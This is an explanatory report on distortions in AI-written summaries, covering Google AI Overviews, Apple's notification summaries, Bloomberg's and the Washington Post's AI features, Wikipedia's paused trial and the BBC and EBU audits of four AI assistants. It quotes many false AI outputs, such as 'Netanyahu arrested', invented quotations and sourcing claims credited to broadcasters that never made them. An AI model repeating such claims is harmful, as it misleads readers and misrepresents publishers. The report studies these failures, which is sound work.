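# Errors in AI summaries shown in place of the original: who notices them and who is blamed

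## What happens when a summary replaces its source

An AI summary is a language model's condensed version of one or more sources, which a reader sees before the sources or instead of them. The best known is the AI Overview that Google puts above its search results. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity answer questions in much the same way. Some phones summarize notifications, and some news sites put AI-written bullet points at the top of their own articles. The source may be a news article, a web page, a scientific paper or a patient's record. A summary distorts its source when it leaves readers with an understanding that the source does not support, which can happen even when every sentence in the summary is true.

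These summaries have spread quickly. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that Google expanded AI Overviews from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. Researchers surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, France, Japan and the United States, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Simon, one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that in the week before the survey, 57% had seen or used AI-written answers or summaries in a search engine, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. His co-author Nielsen adds that more people now come across AI text incidentally than set out to use it.

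In August 2026, 59% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that people may simply have become better at noticing them. Such surveys miss anyone who read a summary without recognising it as one. Google reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, a figure repeated in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, but a person can be counted as a user without reading much of the text.

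### From source to reader

A search engine takes four steps to show an AI summary: retrieval, condensing, display and citation. Google says in a guide for website owners that its ordinary ranking systems handle retrieval, fetching pages from its index for the language model to write from. The model also generates further searches, a technique called query fan-out. If somebody asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Some of the pages behind an answer may therefore address questions the reader never typed.

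A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then condenses those pages into a short text. The median AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited eight references, so the model usually has to merge several texts and drop nearly everything in them. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) argues that tying the text to web results keeps the model from inventing things the way other chatbots might, but concedes that it may still "misinterpret web content or miss context".

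Google shortens long AI Overviews and puts the rest behind a "Show more" button, which Xu and colleagues had to program their software to click. Readers who don't click the button won't see a caveat in the last lines.

Google cites sources by attaching links to the text. A link shows where the text is supposed to come from, but not whether the page supports the sentence beside it. Readers can't always find the source by scrolling down, either. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The layout has changed since they collected their data in March and April. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to the links in May 2026. By July, Google had joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, its conversational search, as its chief executive,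 Pichai, told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

Other products skip some of these steps. A phone that summarizes a notification already has the source, so it doesn't need to retrieve it. A newspaper's bullet points sit directly above the article they summarize, so its readers are in a much better position than the searcher. If a bullet point is wrong, anyone who reads on will see the discrepancy without looking for it.

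A searcher who wants to check a summary has to open a link and find the right passage, perhaps on several pages. Until then, they can compare the summary only with what they already know, and people mostly search for what they do not know. Many never open a link. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 33%. Some of the people who clicked nothing surely got what they needed, but they also gave up their one chance to find out if they had not.

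Google shows AI summaries far more often when people search with a question. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Just over half of the trending searches concerned sport, so the overall share is a poor guide to searching in general. The people most likely to get a summary, those who type a full question, presumably do not know the answer.

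### Five distortions of one news item

Take an invented news item of four sentences:

> Aldbrook council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool. An engineer had found cracks in the beams that hold up its roof. Councillor Joan Pettifer, who voted against the closure, called it "a panic over nothing". The pool will reopen in March if the council can find the £600,000 that repairs will cost.

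A model could distort this item in at least five ways.

1. A wrong fact: "Repairs to the Mill Lane pool will cost £6 million."
2. A misattribution, which credits a statement to a person or outlet that did not make it: "The engineer who inspected the Mill Lane pool called its closure 'a panic over nothing'."
3. Opinion stated as fact: "Aldbrook council has closed the Mill Lane pool in a panic over nothing."
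4. A lost qualification: "The Mill Lane pool will reopen in March."
5. An omission that changes the meaning: "Aldbrook council voted 7–4 to close the Mill Lane pool. Councillor Joan Pettifer called the closure 'a panic over nothing'."

Opinion stated as fact is the only one of these errors that a careful reader could detect from the wording alone. News reports seldom pass judgement in their own voice, so a reader who sees "a panic over nothing" may suspect that the summary has left out whose opinion it is. Milder opinions are harder to spot. If Pettifer had called the closure "unnecessary", most people would not notice the opinion in a summary about "the unnecessary closure of the pool".

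The wrong cost and the misattributed quotation look ordinary unless they clash with something else the reader knows or has read. A builder might question a figure of £6 million for roof beams. A reader who learns from the same summary that the engineer found cracks may wonder why that engineer would talk of panic. Xu and colleagues give a real example, an AI Overview that described Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight of 2026, as a mission that orbits the Moon. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit, but a reader who had never thought about the difference had no reason to doubt the summary.

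Readers can't tell from the summary that a qualification has been lost. "The Mill Lane pool will reopen in March" is a complete and plausible sentence, and it gives no sign that the council still has to find £600,000. The omission is worse, because everything in that version is also in the source. Its reader will probably conclude that the council has permanently closed a pool, for no particular reason, over the objections of a sensible councillor. The reader might wonder why, but short news texts often leave such questions open.

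### Faithfulness and accuracy

A summary is faithful if the source supports its contents, and accurate if its contents are true. Suppose the reporter in Aldbrook misheard the result and wrote that the council voted 7–4 when the vote was 8–3. A summary of the article that gives the vote as 7–4 is faithful but inaccurate, while one that gives it as 8–3, because the model picked up the right figure somewhere else, is accurate but unfaithful.

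AI summaries sometimes contain claims that are unfaithful to their sources but may well be true. One AI Overview in the collection of Xu and colleagues contained the claim that tickets for the Coachella 2026 music festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. This makes it an unsupported claim, meaning one that the cited source contradicts or does not contain. It seems right to count it as a failure even if AXS did sell the tickets, because a reader who followed the links would have found no grounds for believing the claim.

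The distinction between faithfulness and accuracy matters for deciding who should correct an error and how to check for one. The newspaper must correct its 7–4 figure, while the company that runs the model must correct a summary that turns £600,000 into £6 million. Checking faithfulness requires only the summary and its source, but checking accuracy requires some independent knowledge of the vote. Faithfulness can also be unclear when a summary has several sources. An AI Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, which matched one cited page but contradicted another that gave 2023. Xu and colleagues label such claims ambiguous and count them as failures, which is a defensible choice, though not the only one.

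Faithfulness also covers less than one might hope. Software that measures it usually splits a summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can test by themselves, and looks for each of them in the source. The fifth summary of the Aldbrook item would pass that test with full marks, since the vote, the closure and Pettifer's remark are all in the article. A test that starts from the claims in the summary has no way of registering what the model left out. (Xu and colleagues do use a label "omitted", but it marks the reverse case, a claim in the summary that the sources lack.)

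### Who might catch an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It differs from trust, which is well founded when someone has often checked a service and found it reliable, and most claims in AI Overviews do match their cited pages. A person showing automation bias does not check even when a figure such as £6 million for roof beams ought to prompt it. People's reasons for using AI probably make them less likely to check, since someone trying to save time is unlikely to want to open eight links. In the Reuters Institute's survey, Simon reports, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason and only 21% chose more reliable information.

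If the reader misses an error, someone else has to catch it. Several parties could, but only the company that runs the service can change the text directly.

| Who | What they can see | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The summary, and the source after opening it | Their own belief; they can also send the company feedback |
| Publisher of the source | Its own text, and any summary of it that someone happens to find | Mistakes in the source; it can also complain, sue or withdraw its pages |
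| Person described | The facts about themselves, and the summaries that reach them | Nothing directly; they can complain or sue |
| The company's own checks | Summaries in bulk, the retrieved pages and readers' feedback | The summary, the model, and whether a summary appears at all |
| Outside auditors | The summaries that they collect and the cited pages that they can open | Nothing directly; they can publish what they find |
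| Courts | The summaries and evidence that the parties bring | The outcome of one dispute, through damages or an order to the company |
| Regulators | Complaints, and whatever the law lets them demand from the company | The company's conduct, through orders or fines where the law allows them |

Google sees the most errors. Before launching AI Overviews, it used human quality raters, side-by-side comparisons and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. It also collects feedback from readers and looks for fixes that improve many searches at once. This is a sensible way to run a search engine, but it offers little assurance to a person who wants one particular sentence removed. Google's raters also cannot know enough about every councillor in Aldbrook to notice when a summary is wrong about one of them.

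Pettifer does know what she said, but she has difficulty finding the summary. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may give different responses to similar questions, so she could search for her name, find nothing wrong, and never learn what a neighbour read after wording the question differently. The newspaper is in a similar position. Google gives website owners a report on how their pages perform in its AI features, and a setting that decides whether a site may appear there. The report measures visibility and the setting applies to the whole site, so a publisher can't use either to rewrite one bad sentence.

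Outside auditors can work on a larger scale than either. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews and the pages they cited, leaving out social media links, which are hard to collect automatically. Google does not publish its criteria for showing an AI Overview, so the researchers could only infer them from the results. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate how common errors are, but it will almost never contain the particular sentence that harmed someone.

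Courts and regulators depend heavily on other people to notice errors, because a judge sees a false summary only after somebody has found it, kept a copy and sued. Regulators can start their own inquiries, and Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have both looked at AI Overviews. That dispute is about publishers' lost traffic and revenue, though, and a publisher can lose traffic to a summary that contains no errors.

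## News summaries by Apple and by publishers themselves

In October 2024 Apple released Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer phones, tablets and computers. One feature, which Apple presents as a way to cut down on interruptions, condenses an app's alerts into a single notification. It condensed alerts from news organisations in the same way as messages from friends.

The first false news summary to get much attention appeared under the New York Times's name. On 21 November 2024, an iPhone merged three of the paper's alerts into a notification that began "Netanyahu arrested". The paper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, posted a screenshot of the notification. The BBC reported the case the following month but could not verify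 the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment.

By then the BBC had also complained to Apple about a false summary and asked it to fix the problem. Apple Intelligence reached Britain in the second week of December, and within days some readers saw a BBC News notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police in the United States had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of a health insurance company. Mangione had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple declined to comment, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on the company to drop news summaries.

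Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) dates two more errors to Friday 3 January 2025. One notification announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had won only his semi-final. The summary was unfaithful to the story, although its claim became true when he won the final that evening. The other notification read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had made no such announcement. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* tentatively connects this second error with a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player.

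Apple first responded publicly the following Monday. In a statement carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, it promised a software update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written a text. It also said that the summaries were optional and that the software was still in beta, meaning it was unfinished and being tested by the public. Clearer labelling might have stopped readers from blaming the BBC, but it would have left them believing that Mangione had shot himself.

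The errors continued while Apple worked on the label. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) recounts how Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, found a summary of his paper's alerts that wrongly announced the firing of Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's choice for defence secretary. The same notification reported that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to their posts, which it had not yet done. A day later, another reported that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as senator, although the choice belonged to the governor of Florida.

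On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC complained, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that the same update put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning in the settings that they could contain errors. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster welcomed the decision, while Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no newsroom meets with its own headlines. Much of what the public knows about the affair comes from the BBC, which was also the main complainant, but Apple's statements did not dispute any of the examples.

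### Several headlines in one line

A news alert is already a summary. An editor writes it to make sense on its own to someone who sees it on a locked screen and may never open the article. When several alerts from one app accumulated, Apple's software used a language model to rewrite them as one short text, with semicolons between the stories. The programmer Willison (2024) understood this to be a small model that ran on the phone and had about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

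The model had very little room, with between two and eleven words for each story in the four notifications that the BBC reproduced. Some of the words it left out were essential to the meaning. It shortened news of an arrest warrant to "Netanyahu arrested", and it turned Littler's semi-final win into a championship win by omitting "semi-final". Grouping alerts did not create this problem, since a model can also distort a single headline, but every extra story left less space for the others.

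Lack of space doesn't explain the Nadal error. If the BBC is right about the source, the model kept the nationality, the sport and the sexuality but attached them to a much more famous player. Lack of space doesn't really explain the Mangione error either, because "accused of shooting" is only one word longer than "shoots himself". Apple gave no cause for either error in its January statement. A plausible guess is that the model had the right words in its input but combined them wrongly.

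AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, later tested Apple's model for similar mistakes. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave the model 900 deliberately ambiguous social situations to summarize, and 15% of the summaries contained an association that the text did not support. A Google model a third the size did this in 6% of cases, so the small size of Apple's model can't be the whole explanation. Neither figure is an error rate for news alerts, which editors try hard to make unambiguous.

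The same researchers had the model summarize 200 invented news stories. It mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when that person was white, 64% when the person was Black, and over 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. Any one of these summaries could be faithful to its story. The distortion is in which facts the model keeps, so only someone who compares many summaries will see it.

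The false attribution had a simpler cause. Apple's software displayed its text where the publisher's own alert would have been, with the publisher's logo beside it. A small icon marked the notification as grouped, but readers had to know what the icon meant, and everything else they had seen in that position had come from the BBC. The other stories in the line probably also made the false one more believable. The notification about Mangione was right about Syria and South Korea, so a reader who had already heard that news would have had two reasons to believe the third item. In the terms of the Aldbrook example, that item's four words contained both a wrong fact and a misattribution.

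This arrangement also hid the errors from the BBC, which was best able to recognise them because it knew what it had reported. It could not see the summaries on its readers' phones, and it noted that most people's were probably unique because each phone combined whichever alerts its owner received. An editor who installed the app would have seen only the summaries on that one phone. The BBC therefore depended on readers who noticed something odd and took a screenshot.

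Nobody outside Apple can calculate an error rate from such screenshots, because people shared them when something in the notification was wrong. The four that the BBC reproduced contain eleven stories, seven of which the model summarized correctly, but a feature with one error in ten thousand summaries would eventually produce screenshots like these too. Readers could report bad summaries to Apple from their phones, and those reports might have given a better count, but as of January 2025 Apple had not revealed how many it had received.

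### The return of Apple's summaries

Apple restored news summaries for beta testers on 22 July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Everyone else with a compatible phone could use them again when iOS 26 was released that autumn, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports. Apple said that it had improved the summaries. Outsiders can't easily tell by how much, for the same reason that they couldn't easily tell how bad the earlier summaries were.

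In iOS 26, users decide during set-up whether they want summaries of news and entertainment alerts. Those who do see a warning in bright red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The first time the phone groups alerts from a news app, it prompts the user to continue or turn the summaries off. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows that each news summary then appears in italics under the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", a label that Apple doesn't put on summaries from other kinds of app.

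The label helps publishers more than readers, since it names the company whose software wrote the text. Readers see the red warning when they switch the feature on, and may have forgotten it by the time a false summary arrives. Its advice to verify headlines is also awkward to follow, because opening the app to check each one takes longer than reading the original alerts would have, so readers gain nothing from the summary.

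Apple still offers the feature, and its *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the 2026 version, explains how to switch summaries on and choose which apps they cover. Pearl describes a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has also been talking to publishers about paying for news that its voice assistant, Siri, could use in answers. The payments would depend on how much of a publisher's material reached users, and the total budget might run to nine figures. Such a deal would give publishers an income and some bargaining power, but for a publisher in the BBC's position, whether the deal also let it correct an answer would matter more.

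Google had a similar episode but kept the feature. In December 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines with shorter AI-written ones in Discover, the feed of articles in its phone app. An Ars Technica article about the likely cost of the Steam Machine, a games console, appeared under the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although its maker, Valve, had not revealed a price. As on the iPhone, the publisher's name stood beside a headline that its editors had not written, and readers saw the notice about AI only if they tapped for more. Google called this a small experiment, but in January 2026 it told The Verge that the headlines had become a regular feature and that users were satisfied with them.

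A publisher whose alert is summarized falsely can do little except complain. It can't edit the summary or send a correction to the people who saw it, because it doesn't know who they are. It could stop sending alerts, but then it would lose readers because of an error it didn't make. Some publishers have taken other complaints, about Google's summaries, to regulators and courts.

### Bloomberg's bullet points

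Bloomberg News began putting AI summaries on its own articles on 15 January 2025, the day before Apple withdrew its news summaries. *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries* (Roush, 2025) describes three bullet points at the top of each story on the company's terminal, a data service for finance professionals. They were meant to save readers time and help them choose what to read in full.

Bloomberg soon had to remove some of its AI summaries. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed a summary. One summary of a story about tariffs did not attribute a statement about when they would take effect. Another wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans. The New York Times counted at least three dozen articles, a figure Darcy (2025) repeats in *Bloomberg and the Bots*.

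The Washington Times was able to find its examples with a Google search because Bloomberg had left notes on the articles explaining that it had removed a summary and, in some cases, why. Apple's notifications have no such notes. A reader who came back to the steel story could learn that the summary had been wrong, but a reader who had dismissed the notification about Mangione would have had to come across a news report about the error. Bloomberg's notes generally don't show whether the reporter, an editor or a customer spotted the error first, but any of them could point to the same sentence on the same page, and somebody at Bloomberg could remove it.

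Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. This may be true, but a 1% failure rate would probably have produced more than the three dozen known corrections. Three dozen is 1% of 3,600 summaries. Bloomberg would have reached that total by the end of March if it had summarized about 50 stories a day, and an agency of its size very probably published more. Some of the other failures may have been too minor for a correction note, journalists may have caught some before publication, and some may have stayed up uncorrected.

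Bloomberg also said its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication, but staff members told Darcy they could not stop the system from publishing errors. Both statements could be partly right, because a reporter may be able to remove any summary but not see it until readers have, especially if the article goes out in a hurry. A correction ten minutes later is of little use to a trader who acts on a headline within seconds.

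### The Washington Post's podcasts

Testers at the Washington Post found the errors before release, but the company went ahead anyway. In December 2025 the paper introduced "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into an audio briefing. Users of its app choose the topics, length and AI voices. The scripts are essentially AI summaries in audio form. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* quotes an internal review in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

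Those figures probably make the scripts look worse than they were. The Post had told testers to fail a script when in doubt, because it wanted the fullest possible list of problems, and a script with one doubtful sentence counted the same as one full of made-up claims. It is harder to discount the review's forecast that further small changes to the prompts, the instructions given to the model, were unlikely to help much and might add new risks.

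Employees found the same kinds of error within days of the launch. They reported mispronounced names, quotations that the model had invented or attributed to the wrong person, and commentary that was not in the articles. Some scripts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position, so that, unlike in the BBC's case, the publisher's own product was misrepresenting it. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that the paper's head of standards called the errors "frustrating". TheWrap's *Washington Post Staffers Decry New AI Podcast Push* quotes one employee who found it "truly astonishing" that the project had gone ahead.

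The Post did not withdraw the podcast that week. In an interview in OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), a Post representative was still promising that listeners would soon be able to ask the podcast questions. In the app, the Post advised listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, the same two words used in Apple's red warning. This advice suits a podcast even less than a notification, since many people listen while driving or cooking.

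Both publishers ran their own summaries, but the Post had less control over errors than Bloomberg did. Bloomberg's bullet points are the same for everyone who opens an article, so removing one removes it for every later reader. The Post's listeners each put together their own episode, so correcting an invented quotation in one episode helps one person, and the same mistake may appear in others. Like Apple, the Post could change the system or switch it off, but it could not correct a sentence once for everyone, as a newspaper normally does. It did have the articles, scripts and test results in-house, so it did not rely on people sending it screenshots of errors.

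### Wikipedia's summary trial

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, faced objections much earlier. According to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, its summary project grew out of discussions at the 2024 Wikimania conference about making articles easier to understand, especially those full of technical terms. The foundation told Wikipedia's volunteer editors about the experiment on 2 June 2025. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt* (2025) describes a plan to show summaries at the top of selected articles on mobile phones for two weeks. Aya, a language model from the Canadian company Cohere, wrote the summaries, and a yellow label marked them as "unverified".

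Dozens of editors objected at once, and by 12 June the foundation had paused the trial. Accounts differ on whether it had begun. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* refers to an experiment that showed summaries to users, while Tech Newsday describes it as a plan. The editors' objections were not based on a count of errors. One editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation, and another saw no reason to copy Google.

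The episode is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the summaries. They might have been good, and readers who struggle with Wikipedia's articles on mathematics or medicine may have lost something useful. The episode is better evidence about who had the power to object. Wikipedia's editors, who would have had to answer for the summaries as well as the articles, stopped them in about ten days. They have no comparable say over the summaries that Google and other companies make from the same articles.

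## The BBC and EBU tests of AI assistants

Readers' screenshots of Apple's notifications could not show how common the errors were. AI assistants are easier to test because anyone can ask them questions and save the answers. The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity this way in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. It then ran a larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and 21 other broadcasters.

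### The BBC's 100 questions

The BBC drew 100 questions from topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year, such as "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What caused the Valencia floods?". It began every prompt with a request to use BBC News sources where possible, and it lifted the technical blocks that normally keep these assistants off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers on subjects they covered, and many checked answers against articles they had written. They saw the answers in random order, without the companies' names.

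The journalists rated each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". They found a significant issue of some kind in 51% of the answers and any issue in 91%, but the 91% includes slips that they thought would not materially mislead anyone.

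The BBC reports that 19% of answers citing its content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations credited to its articles were either altered or absent from the article cited. Both figures are rough. The journalists found 45 factual errors, and the rating tables imply that about 240 answers cited the BBC, so the 19% seems to be the number of errors divided by the number of answers. An answer with two wrong dates would then count twice. The 13% comes from eight faulty quotations in 62 answers that quoted the BBC. Some of those answers probably contained more than one quotation, in which case the true share of faulty quotations was lower.

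One of the more consequential errors was Gemini's claim that the NHS, Britain's health service, advises smokers who want to quit to use methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit, as a BBC article that Gemini cited earlier in the same answer makes clear. Gemini attached no link to the false sentence, so a smoker who wanted to check it had no obvious source to consult.

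### The same questions in 14 languages

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, and some added questions about local news. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material. NPR in the United States, for example, began its prompts with "Use NPR sources where possible". A total of 271 journalists from the broadcasters reviewed 3,062 answers. Most of the published percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

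| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources supported the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations were right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert got enough information and enough points of view to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer made clear which was which | 6% |
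| Editorialising | Whether the assistant added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's content |

Forty-five percent of answers were rated as having a significant issue on at least one criterion. The share was 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

For accuracy, "significant" meant the same as in the BBC's study. For the other criteria, the journalists judged whether a fault materially affected that aspect of the answer. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the errors the journalists found, describes a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. The sourcing figure doesn't quite fit this description, because the EBU also counted every answer that had no link to a specific page, whether or not its contents were true.

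In the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU presented the 45% as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. A lower figure in the report fits that description better. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented that content through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation.

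### Three errors from the report

VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader would conclude that it had made about one event in nine worse. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT reproduced the 219 and the 25 correctly but left out that researchers had studied only 29 of the disasters, which is a lost qualification like the one in the claim that the Mill Lane pool would reopen in March.

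GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found no information about this on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, but wrote that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The answer presented a lack of coverage as a denial by GPB. A reader could not easily disprove this by following a link, since there was no article to find.

When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, its answer included a section headed "Key Quotes". There it quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article she had said something similar in different words, that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity also quoted the city council, but the BBC's journalists could not find that quotation anywhere. Across the study, 12% of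 the answers that contained direct quotations had a significant problem with them.

Some errors were much easier to catch. One Copilot answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS listed Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. But the journalists, who check facts as part of their job, reported that thoroughly checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU thinks it highly unlikely that ordinary users would check answers that thoroughly.

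### Improvement between the two rounds

The BBC's 51% and the EBU's 45% are not directly comparable because the studies used different questions, languages and raters, so the lower figure does not show that the assistants had improved. Results in the EBU study also varied widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, so the average depends heavily on who took part. The EBU did not design the study to explain these differences, which may partly come from some newsrooms being stricter than others.

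Only the BBC took part in both rounds. Among the answers its own journalists reviewed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU based this comparison on 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, which included the BBC's additional questions. With samples of that size, a fall of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Gemini accounted for much of the fall, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. ChatGPT's result is not very surprising, because both rounds tested a version of the same model, GPT-4o.

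Some improvement between the two rounds seems likely, but its size is uncertain because the BBC changed its method. It used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the second set of questions may also have been easier, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. The BBC had chosen its first questions to reflect a wish to understand a topic in depth, while the shared list in the second round included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?". Coordinating 22 broadcasters also meant fixing the questions further in advance, which left less room for breaking stories, a known weakness of the assistants.

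### What the 45% measures

Most of the 45% of answers with a significant issue had one with sourcing. Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of all answers, and only 14% had significant issues of other kinds alone. Gemini was responsible for 57% of the sourcing failures. Without it, about 18% of answers would have had a significant sourcing issue, and about 34% would have had a significant issue of any kind.

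Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify. For example, it wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" and then linked to other organisations or to nothing. The EBU suspects that the prompts may have caused this, because they asked for a particular broadcaster's material and Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster. Few people ask for a particular broadcaster's sources when they have a question about the news, so Gemini's 76% may well overstate how badly it served ordinary users.

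Whether a sourcing failure should count as much as a false statement depends on what one wants to know. A correct answer without a link misleads nobody, so the 20% figure for accuracy is the better guide to how often people came away misinformed. But links are the main way readers can find out whether an answer is wrong. Broadcasters have another reason to care, because audiences hold news organisations as well as AI companies responsible for such errors, according to a separate survey by the BBC and the pollster Ipsos.

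The average result also depends on the mix of hard and easy questions. The EBU took its questions from real searches and did not try to trick the assistants, but it did not weight the questions by how often people ask them. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts.

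### The raters and their employers

The journalists worked for organisations with an interest in the result. DW, Germany's international broadcaster and one of the participants, reported that the EBU had joined other media groups in a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out". According to Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, the campaign's demands include that AI companies use news only with permission, recognise its value and pay for it. A high error rate supports the broadcasters' case for these demands.

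This is a reason for caution, though it matters more for some criteria than for others. Anyone can check that Francis was no longer pope, but judgements about tone are more open to dispute. NOS objected when ChatGPT referred to "positive developments" in the fight against climate change, because some readers might not consider them positive. In the first study, a BBC reviewer objected to an answer that described the safeguards in a proposed assisted dying law as "strict". Both complaints are reasonable for a public broadcaster, which has to be impartial, but few readers would feel misled by either phrase. The two criteria closest to such disputes, opinion and editorialising, contributed least to the total.

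The journalists in the study did not know which assistant had written each answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day it was generated. They did not mark an answer down for ignoring their employer's material. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that clear evidence supported every significant rating, and a central team went over the data again. These checks were better suited to removing unjustified complaints than to finding errors a journalist had missed, so if they changed the published figures, they probably lowered them.

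Two weaknesses remain. In the first study, a small test of whether different journalists gave the same ratings found only "moderate" agreement, so another panel might have drawn the line between "some" and "significant" elsewhere. The journalists also knew that an AI assistant had written every answer, though not which company's, and neither study included answers written by people for comparison. An editor asked to look for faults in another newsroom's explainer would surely find some, so it is hard to say how much worse than ordinary journalism the assistants were. News organisations do at least have a way to correct an article once somebody reports an error.

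### Replies, and the lack of a repeat

Neither report includes replies from the companies. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* mentions Perplexity's claim that its "Deep Research" mode has 93.9% factuality. That figure is compatible with the EBU's results, because the broadcasters tested Perplexity's free default product and also judged its sourcing and context.

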